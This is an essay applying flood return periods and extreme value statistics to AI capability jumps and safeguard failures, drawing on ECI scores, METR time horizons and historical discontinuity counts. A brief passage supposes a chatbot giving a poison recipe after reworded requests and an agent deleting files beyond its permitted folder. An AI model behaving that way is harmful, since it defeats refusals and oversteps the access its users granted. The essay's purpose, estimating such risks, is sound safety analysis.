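# Return periods and sudden jumps in AI capability

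## What a return period is, and why it is asked of AI

A return period is the average time between events of at least a given size. Hydrologists use it to describe hazards that are rare in any one place. For example, a river reaches or exceeds the height of a "100-year flood" once every hundred years on average. Engineers use return periods to size dams and bridges, and insurers use them to set premiums. Some people would like similar figures for sudden leaps in what artificial intelligence (AI) systems can do and for breakdowns of the safeguards around them. Whether this is possible depends on the assumptions behind a return period, which are easy to see in the case of floods.

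The starting point is a yearly chance. The exceedance probability, p, is the chance that an event larger than a stated size occurs in one period, usually a year. The return period T is its reciprocal:

T = 1/p

An event with a yearly chance of 1% has a return period of 100 years, and one with a yearly chance of 0.2% has a return period of 500 years. The return period is the reciprocal of the yearly chance because it is the average wait for the event. If the event has the same chance p every year, regardless of what happened before, the chance that it first occurs in year n is (1 − p)^(n−1) × p, and the mean of n is 1/p. Similarly, a die has a 1/6 chance of landing on six, so a player waits six throws for a six on average. The size of event that corresponds to a given return period is called the return level.

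Analysts can estimate a river's 100-year flood without centuries of records. They take the highest flow of each year at one gauge, fit a probability distribution to those peaks, and read the estimate from the distribution's upper tail, often beyond any flow in the record. The estimate is sometimes imprecise. The US Geological Survey explainer *We had a "100-year flood" two years in a row* gives the example of the Big Piney River in Missouri, where the 90% range for the 100-year flood runs from 36,600 to 56,400 cubic feet per second, or from 20.6 to 22.85 feet in river height.

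A homeowner or a bridge builder usually cares about a span of years. To get the chance of at least one event in M years, it is easiest to work out the chance of none. One year passes without the event with chance 1 − 1/T, and M years in a row do so with that number multiplied by itself M times. Everything else is the chance of at least one:

1 − (1 − 1/T)^M

A house on the edge of the 100-year floodplain has a 1 − 0.99^30, or 26%, chance of being flooded at least once during a 30-year mortgage. Over a full century, the chance is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%, so more than a third of centuries will pass without a 100-year flood.

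| Return period | Chance in 1 year | In 10 years | In 30 years | In 100 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 years | 10% | 65% | 96% | over 99.9% |
| 100 years | 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |
| 500 years | 0.2% | 2% | 6% | 18% |

Any event with a long return period, not just a 100-year flood, has roughly a 63% chance of occurring within a span equal to that period. This is because the chance of it not occurring, (1 − 1/T)^T, approaches 1/e, about 0.37, as the return period T grows.

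### Two misreadings

A "100-year flood" has a 1% chance of happening in any year, regardless of when the last one occurred. People often hear the term as a timetable, but a town that flooded last spring is not safe for a century, and a town that has stayed dry for 120 years is not overdue. Under the formula, 37% of centuries contain no such flood, 37% contain exactly one, and 26% contain two or more. Floods on real rivers are also irregularly spaced. On the Embarras River in Illinois, USGS found that the gaps between "10-year floods" over 98 years of record ranged from 4 to 28 years, with an average of about 10. A 28-year gap is not unusual in a record of that length. With a yearly chance of 10% and about nine gaps, the chance that at least one runs that long is about 40%.

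The other misreading is to take a single occurrence, or two close together, as proof that the experts had the number wrong. At any one gauge, the chance of 100-year floods in two consecutive years is 1 in 10,000. But the USGS runs more than 7,500 gauges. Even if the figure for every gauge were correct, about 75 gauges would record a 100-year flood in an average year. If floods at different gauges were also independent, a back-to-back pair would occur at some gauge in about half of all years.

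A single flood is still modest evidence about the return period, and its weight can be calculated. Suppose an analyst is deciding between a return period of 100 years and one of 20. A flood this year is five times as likely under the shorter period, so it should multiply the odds on that period by five. Two floods in a decade at a gauge picked in advance should cast more doubt on the 100-year figure, because they would have only a 0.4% chance if it were right. Years without a flood are weaker evidence than people suppose. The chance of thirty such years in a row is 74% if the yearly risk is 1%, and still 40% if the risk is 3%.

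Partly because of these confusions, the USGS now encourages people to use the term "1-percent annual exceedance probability flood", which is clumsy but doesn't imply that floods come on a schedule.

### What the formula takes for granted

The arithmetic above is reliable only if three conditions hold. One is that the event must be repeatable, meaning that it can happen again and an observer would recognise it as the same kind of event. A flood meets this condition because the gauge stays where it is, the threshold is a number, and each year supplies another trial. The fall of the Roman Empire does not, because although one can argue about how likely it was, there is no series of trials over which to average a wait.

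The trials must also be independent, meaning that what happened last year doesn't affect this year's chances. USGS's *Floods* states this assumption and concludes that "each year begins with the same 1-percent chance". Without independence, the risk over a period can change even if the average wait stays the same. Suppose a river's great floods always come in pairs, in consecutive years, with one pair every 200 years on average. The river still averages one great flood per hundred years, so a table of averages would list it as a 100-year event. But the chance of at least one in a given century is about 40%, compared with 63% if the floods were independent, because pairing them leaves longer gaps.

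Finally, the probability distribution behind the observations must stay the same over time, a property statisticians call stationarity. A stationary river can still rise and fall wildly, as long as the odds of each height don't change. An engineer can then learn those odds from the past record and apply them to the future. Milly, Betancourt and colleagues (2008), in *Stationarity is dead*, describe stationarity as the idea that natural systems "fluctuate within an unchanging envelope of variability", and argue that climate change has made it unsound to rely on. Other hydrologists dispute this.

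Stationarity is easy to confuse with independence. With a die, independence means that one throw doesn't influence the next, and stationarity means that the faces stay the same between throws. Floods on a river below a growing city can be independent without being stationary. This year's flood may have no effect on next year's, but each new car park sends rain into the channel faster and makes floods more likely. The old record then no longer gives the current odds, and what used to be a 100-year flood may now be a 40-year flood.

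### The two AI events

A capability jump is a gain in measured AI ability well beyond what the previous trend predicted for that date. Steady improvement does not count, however fast it is. The size of a jump is measured from the trend, so it depends on which trend the analyst draws, and trends can change. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, compared how well several candidate curves predicted held-out data on four measures of capability. Three of the four showed strong evidence of acceleration, which Epoch AI attributes to reasoning models, systems that work through a problem at length before they answer. A model that scores far above the older, slower trend may therefore be in line with the newer one.

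A safeguard failure happens when a model does something its training or protections should have prevented. A chatbot that normally refuses to explain how to make a poison might supply the recipe the fortieth time a user rewords the request. An agent, meaning a model that acts through software tools, might delete files outside the folder it had permission to touch. Here it is natural to start with the probability of failure per attempt, meaning one request or one task, and then calculate the probability per year. If each attempt has a one-in-a-million chance of causing a failure, and users make a million attempts a year, the formula gives a 63% chance of at least one failure in the year. As before, this calculation requires the attempts to be independent and the chance of failure to stay the same.

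### Two scales for measuring ability

To measure the size of a capability jump, an analyst needs a scale comparable to the height of a flood. Most of the data come from two such scales.

The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is Epoch AI's single scale for comparing models over time. Ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test tasks, stop being informative once models get nearly everything right. The ECI avoids this by combining 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI. Where the same models have taken several benchmarks, their results show which ones are harder, and a model earns a higher index by doing well on the hard ones. The scale has no upper limit and its numbers are arbitrary, with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, set at 130 and OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, set at 150. Only the differences between scores matter, and in theory a rise from 100 to 110 is as impressive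 as one from 140 to 150. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, a comparison from the second half of 2026, put OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra at the top with 166.

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced the time horizon in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa, West and colleagues, 2025). It is the length of task, in human working time, that a model completes half the time. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, for most tasks METR pays skilled people to do the work and takes the geometric mean of their successful times. It then runs the model six times on each task, fits an S-shaped curve to the model's chance of success against human time, and finds the duration at which the curve crosses 50%. Most of the tasks involve software engineering, machine learning or cybersecurity. METR's David Rein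 gave examples in a 2025 interview with Daniel Filan, *David Rein on METR Time Horizons*: guessing from file names which file holds a password takes a person seconds, writing a short script to process a data file takes minutes, and repairing a neural network with scrambled internals takes about eight hours. The AI itself usually works for much less time than its horizon. Its chance of success can also vary widely between tasks of the same length. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes, and on tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and varied from run to run on the rest.

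Neither scale is as uniform as a river gauge, on which a foot is the same rise in water at any height. A doubling of the time horizon may be a large step or a small one. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AIs and found that tasks hardly get more difficult for AI as the time a human needs goes from 2 to 30 minutes. An increase in the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold. When Epoch AI launched the ECI, a gain of 5 points matched roughly one doubling of the time horizon. If doublings are unequal steps, that ratio can't hold everywhere, and the same new model could count as a jump on one scale and as routine progress on the other.

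Measurement error also matters. In Epoch AI's September 2026 data, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has a score of 162.5, with an interval from 159.3 to 165.8. This interval describes uncertainty relative to two reference models, whose scores Epoch AI fixes by construction. Past scores can also change as new results come in, because Epoch AI fits all the data together.

Long time horizons are also hard to measure. In May 2026 METR warned that its tasks could not give reliable readings above 16 hours. Its November update added much longer and more open-ended tasks, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Even so, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues warn in the full title of that update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026), that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. A high reading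 on either scale can also give a misleading picture of how well a model does ordinary work. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI. None met the standard for an employee, including the two with the highest ECI scores.

### Who wants the number

AI developers have the most immediate use for return periods. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, the company's own safety rules, sets thresholds for what its AI can do. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a threshold that Anthropic crosses when overall capability progress reaches, or looks set to reach, twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research, provided that automated research plausibly explains the speed-up. Anthropic said in its stock-market filing that it "may imminently meet" this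 threshold, and Cotra thinks it already has. A developer in that position would want to know, well in advance, the chance of crossing such a threshold before its precautions are ready, which is the same kind of estimate as the probability of a flood over a stated period.

In the 1960s the US government based its National Flood Insurance Program on the flood that has a 1% chance of happening in any year, as a compromise between protecting the public and regulating too strictly. A regulator who wanted to set a similar standard for AI companies would first have to know how bad the 1%-a-year failure is. An insurer would need the probability to set a price. A 1% yearly chance of a $10 million loss costs $100,000 a year to cover, before expenses and profit. If the true chance is 5%, an insurer charging that price loses $400,000 a year on average.

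The flood formula assumes that the event repeats, that the trials are independent, and that the odds stay the same from one trial to the next. Using it for capability jumps or safeguard failures means making the same assumptions, so the question is which of them hold in each case.

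## Defining a jump and counting past ones

To count floods, a hydrologist picks a height and counts the years in which the river rose above it. Counting capability jumps takes more preparation because each jump is a departure from a trend. The analyst has to choose a scale for ability, decide whether to count lasting changes of pace or only single steps, and pick a unit for the size of a step. Reasonable people make these choices differently, so they can find dozens of jumps or none in the same history.

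### Smooth on one scale, sudden on another

Most benchmarks give the percentage of correct answers. Percentages bunch up near 0 and 100. Going from 50% to 51% removes one error in fifty, while going from 98% to 99% removes half of them. Statisticians therefore often work with log-odds, which for a chance p of answering correctly are

ln(p / (1 − p))

Suppose the first model in a series has log-odds of −4 and each new model gains 2. Accuracy then goes from 2% to 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. The percentages show a slow start, two jumps of 38 points and a slowdown, although every release improved by the same amount in log-odds.

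All-or-nothing scoring makes the effect stronger. Suppose the task is a sum with a ten-digit answer, and the test gives credit only if every digit is right. A model that has probability p of getting each digit right, independently of the others, has probability p^10 of getting the whole answer right.

| Chance of getting each digit right | Wrong digits, on average | Chance of getting the whole answer right |
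|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5 | 0.1% |
| 60% | 4 | 0.6% |
| 70% | 3 | 3% |
| 80% | 2 | 11% |
| 90% | 1 | 35% |
| 100% | 0 | 100% |

The model improves by the same amount from each row to the next. The average number of wrong digits falls steadily, but most of the increase in fully correct answers comes in the last step. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the extreme case, in which a score rises smoothly with a model's size but the test records only whether the score has passed a threshold, so the recorded result goes from 0 to 1 at a single point.

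### The dispute over "emergent abilities"

In the early 2020s, researchers argued about whether sudden gains in language models were real or came from this kind of scoring. Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones do not, and listed dozens of examples. OpenAI's GPT-3 models scored close to zero on short arithmetic problems until they reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a network), and then did far better. On Word in Context, a test of word meaning, even the largest GPT-3 did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that its design was the reason. Google's PaLM later beat chance at 540 billion parameters without a major design change, so extrapolating from GPT-3's results would have given the wrong prediction.

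In 2023 Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that the jumps came mainly from the choice of metric. Their mathematical model is the p^10 calculation above, with tokens (the chunks of text a language model produces) in place of digits. To test it, they rescored the same GPT-3 arithmetic answers by how many tokens would have to change to correct them, instead of by whether they were perfect. Measured this way, the gain was gradual instead of sudden.

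They also blamed short tests. A model with a true success rate of 0.6% has a 55% chance of getting nothing right on a 100-question test, so it can easily appear to have no ability. When Schaeffer and his co-authors generated more questions, even the small GPT-3 models beat chance. They also found that over 92% of the claimed cases on BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, appeared under two metrics. One gives credit only for an exact match, and the other only if the model puts the highest probability on the correct option.

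Wei and colleagues had anticipated part of this, warning that exact-match scoring could make gradual improvement look sudden. On six BIG-Bench tasks, they found that the probability small models assigned to the right answers rose with scale even while accuracy stayed flat. They still thought metrics didn't fully explain the jumps. Some jumps occurred on classification tasks, which have no long answer to get partly right, and the rising probability didn't help them predict where accuracy would start to rise sharply.

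Later work partly supports both positions. The 2025 review *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* cites a finding by Du and colleagues that abilities appear once a model's pretraining loss (its error in predicting text) falls to a threshold, and that this threshold remains when performance is measured with continuous metrics.

The most useful result for estimating how often jumps occur comes from *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin and colleagues, 2025). The team trained small models on addition hundreds of times, changing only the random seed, which sets a network's starting values, and then tested them on longer sums than any in the training data. At many sizes the runs fell into two clusters, one that had learned to add long numbers and one that had not. As the models grew, the share of successful runs rose gradually. A researcher who trains one model at each size would see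 a sudden jump when a run happens to land in the successful cluster. The two clusters remained when the team switched to a continuous measure of error, so all-or-nothing scoring doesn't fully explain them.

The same thing happened with a real language model. Zhao and colleagues took the half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5, reset its upper layers at random 80 times, and retrained it each time on news text mixed with 10% MMLU questions, which come from a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. Some runs learned to answer in the required format, while others kept scoring near zero. The 1.5-billion-parameter model learned it consistently. *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns* (2026) found that the timing of new abilities during training was similarly random. In small models, an ability appeared abruptly when the network learned which parts of the text to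 attend to.

If this holds for larger models, a jump has a definite probability at each size, which is the kind of quantity needed to calculate a return period. But the probability rises with size, so it isn't stationary. Estimating it also takes many training runs, and nobody repeats a frontier model's training 80 times to measure how often it succeeds.

The smoother scale is usually better for forecasting, but sometimes only success on the whole task matters. A bank transfer with one wrong digit goes to the wrong account, and code written to break into a server either gets in or doesn't. An analyst who cares about such outcomes can reasonably count a jump in whole-task success, though the jump may still be predictable. In the table above, anyone who tracked accuracy on individual digits could have calculated when accuracy on whole answers would rise sharply.

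### When a new test replaces an old one

As models improve, benchmark makers replace their tests with harder versions. An analyst who joins the old scores to the new ones can mistake the switch for a change in AI. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (Costa, 2026) compares seven systems that METR measured on both version 1.0 and version 1.1 of its time-horizon test. Two systems that were one doubling apart on the old version were about 1.2 doublings apart on the new one, with a 95% interval from 1.02 to 1.39. If time horizons had been doubling every six months on the old version, an analyst who switched versions partway through would see them start doubling every five months, even if the pace of AI progress had not changed.

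Costa compared six systems on MMLU and its harder successor, MMLU-Pro. In log-odds, the gaps between systems were nearly the same on both tests, with a ratio of 0.98. In raw percentages, they were 1.31 times as large on MMLU-Pro. Switching tests would therefore create a false acceleration in raw percentages but almost none in log-odds.

These comparisons used six or seven systems, so Costa could reliably detect only distortions of about 25% or more. Costa estimates that detecting a 10% distortion would take 23 to 31 systems tested on both versions. An analyst should count a jump that coincides with a new version of the test only if the jump also appears among models that took the same version.

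### Measuring a jump in years

Points on a benchmark mean little to anyone who doesn't follow it, and nobody can compare them with metres or miles per hour. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, wanted to compare jumps across the whole history of technology, so it converted them to years. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), which the group last substantially updated in 2020, asks how many years early a development came:

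size of jump = (gain since the last data point ÷ past yearly rate) − years since the last data point

Suppose a technology stood at 600 units five years ago and had been gaining 2 units a year. A new machine now reaches 800. The gain of 200 units would have taken 100 years at the old rate, but only five years have passed, so the jump is 95 years. AI Impacts called a jump of at least 10 years "substantial" and one of at least 100 years "large".

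The result depends heavily on the past rate, which researchers had to judge from the data. AI Impacts (2019) chose a shape for each trend, usually a straight line or an exponential, and took the average rate between the first and last points of the period it considered relevant. The *Great Eastern*, a British steamship of the 1850s, weighed about five times as much as any earlier ship. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend. But the navy's ships had been growing faster than exponentially, and the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years ahead of a curve that allows for this.

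The size of a jump also depends on what the trend includes. The Eiffel Tower was a jump of about 10,000 years in the trend for the height of the tallest structure ever built, because people had barely surpassed the pyramids in over four thousand years. It was a jump of 54 years in the trend for the tallest structure standing at the time.

One example from AI is AlexNet, the neural network that won the 2012 ImageNet image-recognition contest with an error rate of 16.4%. No earlier entrant had got below 25%. AI Impacts' *Effect of AlexNet on historic trends in image recognition* put the jump at 3 years using the raw error rate, 4 using its logarithm and 6 using its reciprocal. The contest had run for only two years before AlexNet, so there was too little data to tell which trend was right.

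A change of slope also makes later jumps harder to count. After a single step, progress continues at the old rate from a higher level, so an analyst can measure the next step in the same way. But if the slope changes, ordinary progress will keep looking like a series of jumps until the analyst adopts the new rate. In 1987, for example, a new ceramic raised the highest temperature at which any known material superconducts, or carries electricity without resistance. The gain equaled 140 years of progress at the previous rate of 0.41 degrees a year. The record then rose by 5.7 degrees a year, and at that rate the same gain would have taken about ten years.

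Jumps often coincide with changes in the rate of progress. Grace (2020), in *Discontinuous progress in history*, reports that 15 of the AI Impacts trends had a sharp change in their rate of progress, and that in 14 of them at least one such change coincided with a jump. Grace describes this as a quick observation that needs checking. If it is right, we should expect faster progress after a jump.

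### What AI Impacts counted

The investigation covered 38 trends (37 by the count at the start of Grace's article), from the height of buildings to the strength of explosives. AI Impacts called a jump "robust" if a researcher judged that it clearly broke with the earlier trend and wasn't a stray point in patchy data. One event could produce jumps in several trends. The first non-stop flight across the Atlantic, for example, set records for both passengers and military payloads.

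| | At least 10 years | At least 100 years | At least 10 years and robust | At least 100 years and robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jumps | 88 | 39 | 20 | 14 |
| Events behind them | 63 | 29 | 15 | 10 |
| Trends with at least one, out of 38 | 20 | 15 | 16 | 12 |

The ten events in the last column are the Pyramid of Djoser, the *Great Eastern*, the first and second transatlantic telegraph cables, the first non-stop transatlantic flight, the George Washington Bridge, the Paris Gun (a German cannon of the First World War), nuclear weapons, the first intercontinental ballistic missile and the 1987 superconductor. Whether even these count as jumps depends on the metric. The first telegraph cable was a jump of more than 2,000 years for a message of 140 characters, but it was so slow that a ship would have delivered a message of more than about 1,400 words sooner.

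The transatlantic flight shows how gradual progress can produce a jump. Aeroplanes had been getting faster since 1903, but none could set a transatlantic record until one had the range to cross, in 1919. That aeroplane was about four times as fast as the best liner. An engineer tracking both speed and range could have predicted the jump, much as someone tracking the digits could predict the whole answers.

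AI Impacts found that a trend had on average 0.001 large, robust jumps a year. Taken at face value, this is a return period of 1,000 years for any one trend, or about a 10% chance per century. There are good reasons not to take it at face value:

- The researchers looked for cases that seemed discontinuous. They collected about ninety suggestions, partly by asking on Facebook and Quora, offering a bounty and searching for images of abrupt graphs. AI Impacts therefore treats its frequencies as a loose upper bound for similar trends.
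- The answer depends on how one averages. The figure of 0.001 is the average of the trends' separate rates. Pooling all the years of all the trends gives about 0.0002, a return period of 5,000 years, because a few trends include thousands of ancient years with hardly any data.
- The jumps bunch together. Most came after 1800, when progress was faster and records were better. Four of the ten large, robust events concern speed across the Atlantic, and the *Great Eastern* laid the second telegraph cable.

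The number of jumps also depends on the kind of metric. Sixteen of the trends measured a feature of a product, such as the size of a ship, and these produced 73 of the 88 jumps. Measures closer to the purpose of the activity were smoother. The two AI trends, image recognition and chess, were smoother too. The ratings of the best chess programs between 1984 and 2018 contain no ten-year jump, and are so regular that Grace singles out a point in 2008 that was four years ahead of the trend. Two trends are too few to say that AI is smoother than other technologies, and both predate today's language models.

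### A less selected sample

Estimating a base rate requires cases that weren't chosen for their jumps. The forecaster Nuño Sempere took 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list on the history of technology, whose editors presumably weren't thinking about discontinuities. After reading about each one, Sempere judged that 19 had a discontinuity, 13 might have had one and 18 probably hadn't. Twelve of the technologies, or 24%, had a big discontinuity. Sempere guessed that a third of those would pass AI Impacts' stricter test, which gives 4 in 50, or 8%. The rate in the AI Impacts collection is 32%.

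This sample is less biased, but the measurements are rougher. Sempere relied on personal judgement, mostly after reading an encyclopedia article, and acknowledged that someone interested in discontinuities may see too many. The discount of two-thirds has some support, because only three of the eight technologies that both projects covered showed a jump in AI Impacts' data, while Sempere had rated nearly all eight as plausible cases of a big jump.

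To get a yearly rate, Sempere measured the wait before each technology's first big jump, counting from 1750 or from the start of the technology if that was later. Excluding printing, which jumped in the fifteenth century, the eleven waits averaged 88 years, or roughly 1% a year. But this rate covers only technologies that did jump, and leaves out the evidence from the years in which the other 38 had no big jump. If those 38 had existed for 150 years on average, the list would contain eleven first jumps in about 6,700 years of waiting, or about one every 600 years. Sempere multiplied the 1% by a rounded 10% chance that a technology ever has a large, robust jump, which gave about 0.1% a year for a technology picked at random.

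For AI, Sempere raised these figures to a 30% chance of ever having such a jump and, if it does, a 2% chance per year, but admitted having no principled method for the adjustment. The final number therefore depends mostly on Sempere's view of AI and little on the count of past technologies.

### How large are record improvements?

An analyst can also record the size of every improvement and see how often very large ones occur, without deciding in advance which ones are jumps. Erdil and Sevilla (2023) did this in *Power-Law Trends in Speedrunning and Machine Learning*. They used 1,731 records from 25 categories of speedrunning, the sport of finishing a video game as fast as possible, which has long, reliable lists of records. For machine learning, they used 1,552 record improvements on 435 benchmarks and measured each in log-odds so that gains near 100% would not look too small.

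They modelled the size s of the improvement on record number t as

ln(s) = α + β ln(t) + ε

Here α is the size of the first improvement, β determines how quickly improvements shrink, and ε is random variation. Erdil and Sevilla estimated β at about −0.57 for machine learning, so the tenth improvement on a benchmark is typically about a quarter the size of the first. The standard deviation of ε is about 1 on a logarithmic scale, so 95% of improvements fall between about one-seventh and seven times the typical size. They conclude that an improvement ten times as large as recent ones should occur about once in 50 improvements.

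"Once in 50" counts improvements rather than years, unlike a return period. The frontier of the ECI, meaning the highest score so far, rose 17 times between March 2023 and June 2026, or about five times a year, so 50 improvements would take about ten years. Fifty improvements accumulate much faster across hundreds of benchmarks. At a rate of one in 50, the 1,552 improvements in the study would include about thirty such jumps, just as some river gauge somewhere records a 100-year flood every year.

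The benchmark results end in November 2021, and no benchmark had more than 13 improvements. The model leaves out changes of slope. Erdil and Sevilla saw a few in the speedrunning records, but too few to model, and no category seemed to have more than one.

### One release, measured several ways

The first reasoning models are the obvious candidates for a recent jump, and its size can be calculated from Epoch AI's table of ECI scores. Claude 3.5 Sonnet set a record of 130.00 on 20 June 2024. OpenAI's o1-mini, a small reasoning model, reached 136.64 on 12 September, 84 days (0.23 years) later. The earlier trend, for models without reasoning, was about 6 points a year, so the gain of 6.64 points equalled 6.64/6 = 1.11 years of progress. That put o1-mini 1.11 − 0.23 = 0.88 years ahead of the trend.

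This is far below AI Impacts' 10-year cut-off. o1-mini would have needed a score of about 191 to meet it, and the highest score in the table, from June 2026, is 162.5. The jump also would not easily count as robust. On the day of release, Epoch AI's fitted line for models without reasoning was at about 132.6, and its 90% band for the next record-setting model reached 137.7, so o1-mini was inside the band.

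The estimate of 0.88 years is uncertain. Epoch AI's 90% interval for o1-mini's score runs from 133.0 to 138.0, which puts the jump anywhere from 0.3 to 1.1 years. The past rate is uncertain too. Epoch AI fitted its trend to models released up to February 2025, so it used data that was not available in September 2024. AI Impacts' rule would use the average rate from GPT-4, in March 2023, to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. That rate is only 3.0 points a year on today's scores, which makes the jump 2.0 years. The interval for GPT-4's score extends slightly above 130. If its true score were that high, there would have been no progress between those two models, and the size of the jump in years would be undefined.

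Erdil and Sevilla's approach makes the same release, o1-mini, look more unusual. Its gain of 6.6 points was nearly six times the median of the previous four record improvements, which was 1.1 points. If their estimate of random variation also applied to the ECI, about one improvement in 20 would be that large.

| How the analyst measures o1-mini | Size |
|---|---|
| Points above the previous record | 6.6 |
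| Years ahead, at 6 points a year (trend fitted to February 2025) | 0.9 |
| Years ahead, at 3 points a year (average from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet) | 2.0 |
| Years ahead, at 14 points a year (the pace afterwards) | 0.2 |
| Multiple of the median of the last four improvements | 5.8 |

The pace more than doubled after o1-mini, from 6 points a year to 14, which affects both the number and the size of jumps. OpenAI's o1 followed in December 2024, gaining another 6.0 points in 96 days. At the old rate, that gain came 0.7 years early and counts as another jump, but at the new rate it came only about two months early. An analyst who keeps the old trend would count two jumps in just over three months, while one who allows for a change of slope might count one such change and no jumps.

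AI Impacts chose its cut-offs for trends that often span centuries. The ECI data used here begin in 2023, so a cut-off for AI has to be much lower, and small changes in it can affect which models count as jumps. Both o1-mini and o1 count with a cut-off of half a year of progress at the old rate, but neither counts with a cut-off of one year.

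## Fitting a tail to the largest gains

A count of past jumps gives no direct estimate for a jump larger than any on record. To get one, an analyst fits a curve to the largest observations so far and extends it beyond them. If the observations are independent and come from one unchanging distribution, two theorems narrow the choice of curve to families with two or three adjustable numbers. Those numbers are hard to estimate, especially the shape parameter, which determines whether the tail has an upper limit.

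### Block maxima

The older method divides the record into equal blocks, usually years, and keeps only the largest value in each. Under the Fisher–Tippett–Gnedenko theorem, these maxima tend to follow a generalized extreme value (GEV) distribution, much as averages of many independent draws tend to follow a bell curve under the central limit theorem.

More precisely, let M_n be the largest of n independent draws from one distribution. M_n tends to rise as n grows, so the theorem concerns the rescaled maximum (M_n − b_n)/a_n, where a_n > 0 and b_n are constants that may differ for each n. If some choice of constants makes the rescaled maximum settle into a stable distribution, and not just a single value, that distribution must have the form

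G(x) = exp{−[1 + ξ(x − μ)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

G(x) is the chance that the largest value in a block is no more than x. The location μ shifts the curve along the x-axis, the scale σ stretches it, and ξ is the shape. The formula applies wherever the expression in square brackets is positive. As ξ approaches zero, G(x) becomes exp{−exp[−(x − μ)/σ]}.

The shape-zero case is easy to derive. Suppose each draw exceeds x with chance e^(−x), which is the exponential distribution. The chance that the maximum of n draws, minus ln n, stays below x is (1 − e^(−x)/n)^n. As n grows, this approaches exp(−e^(−x)), which is the GEV distribution with location 0, scale 1 and shape 0.

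With a positive shape, the tail is heavy: very large values remain possible and their chances shrink slowly. With a negative shape, no value can exceed μ − σ/ξ. To find the return level for a period of T years, the analyst sets G(x) equal to 1 − 1/T and solves for x:

x_T = μ + (σ/ξ){[−ln(1 − 1/T)]^(−ξ) − 1}

When ξ = 0, the return level is μ − σ ln[−ln(1 − 1/T)]. For a hypothetical river whose yearly peaks have a location μ of 20 feet and a scale σ of 2 feet, the return levels depend on the shape ξ as follows.

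| Shape | 10-year flood | 100-year flood | 1,000-year flood |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.2 (ceiling at 30 feet) | 23.6 feet | 26.0 feet | 27.5 feet |
| 0 | 24.5 feet | 29.2 feet | 33.8 feet |
| +0.2 | 25.7 feet | 35.1 feet | 49.8 feet |

The three rivers would look much the same over ten years, because their 10-year floods are within about two feet of each other, but their 1,000-year floods are 22 feet apart. Estimates of rare events therefore depend heavily on the shape of the tail, and we can learn little about that shape from ordinary observations.

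Block maxima suit a gauge with a century of data, but the AI series is far too short. Among the record-setting reasoning models in Epoch AI's table, starting from o1-mini in September 2024, the largest gain over the previous record was 6.03 points in 2024, 2.77 in 2025 and 3.16 in the first half of 2026. Fitting three unknowns to these three maxima leaves no data to check the fit. The method also discards six of the seven record gains from 2025. Shorter blocks would give more maxima, but each would be the largest of only one or two gains, and the theorem applies to the largest of many.

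### Peaks over threshold

The alternative is to keep every observation above a high threshold u, whichever year it falls in. The Pickands–Balkema–de Haan theorem says what the excesses, the amounts by which observations exceed u, should look like. Under the same conditions as before, as u rises, their distribution approaches the generalized Pareto distribution. The chance that an excess is greater than y is approximately

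[1 + ξy/σ]^(−1/ξ)

Here σ is a new scale that depends on the threshold, but the shape ξ is the same as in the GEV distribution. When ξ = 0, the formula becomes e^(−y/σ). A negative shape again implies a ceiling, this time at u − σ/ξ. The mean excess is σ/(1 − ξ) if ξ is below 1.

This chance applies to one exceedance, so turning it into a return period also requires λ, the number of exceedances per year. The expected number of events above x per year is λ times the tail probability, and the average wait is its reciprocal:

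T = 1 / {λ[1 + ξ(x − u)/σ]^(−1/ξ)}

If a river passes its threshold four times a year and one exceedance in 200 reaches the top of the levee, the return period is 1/(4 × 0.005) = 50 years.

The analyst chooses the threshold. A low threshold includes ordinary observations that the theorem does not cover, which can pull the fitted curve away from the true tail, while a high one leaves few observations and makes the estimates noisy. A common method is to plot the mean excess against the threshold and pick the lowest threshold above which the plot looks straight, because generalized Pareto data produce a straight line. The line is flat if the shape is zero, rises if it is positive and falls if it is negative.

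A 2025 competition shows how much data people normally have for fitting a tail. Entrants received four 165-year runs of a climate model and had to estimate how often three extreme rainfall events would occur across fifty runs. Two of the events never occurred in the four runs, and the third occurred once. The winners, de Vilmarest and Wintenberger (2025), fixed the shape parameter at zero because extrapolation is so sensitive to it (*Assessing Extrapolation of Peaks Over Thresholds with Martingale Testing*). For two of the events, they chose a threshold that only one day in 2,000 exceeds, which left about 120 of their 240,900 days. They ruled out a threshold that would have left 24.

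### Twelve record gains

Epoch AI's series has twelve record gains after o1-mini, ending with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. In order, they are 6.03, 1.96, 2.43, 0.45, 2.49, 0.29, 2.77, 2.01, 1.15, 2.33, 3.16 and 0.77 points, with a mean of 2.15. They came over 635 days, a rate of 6.9 a year.

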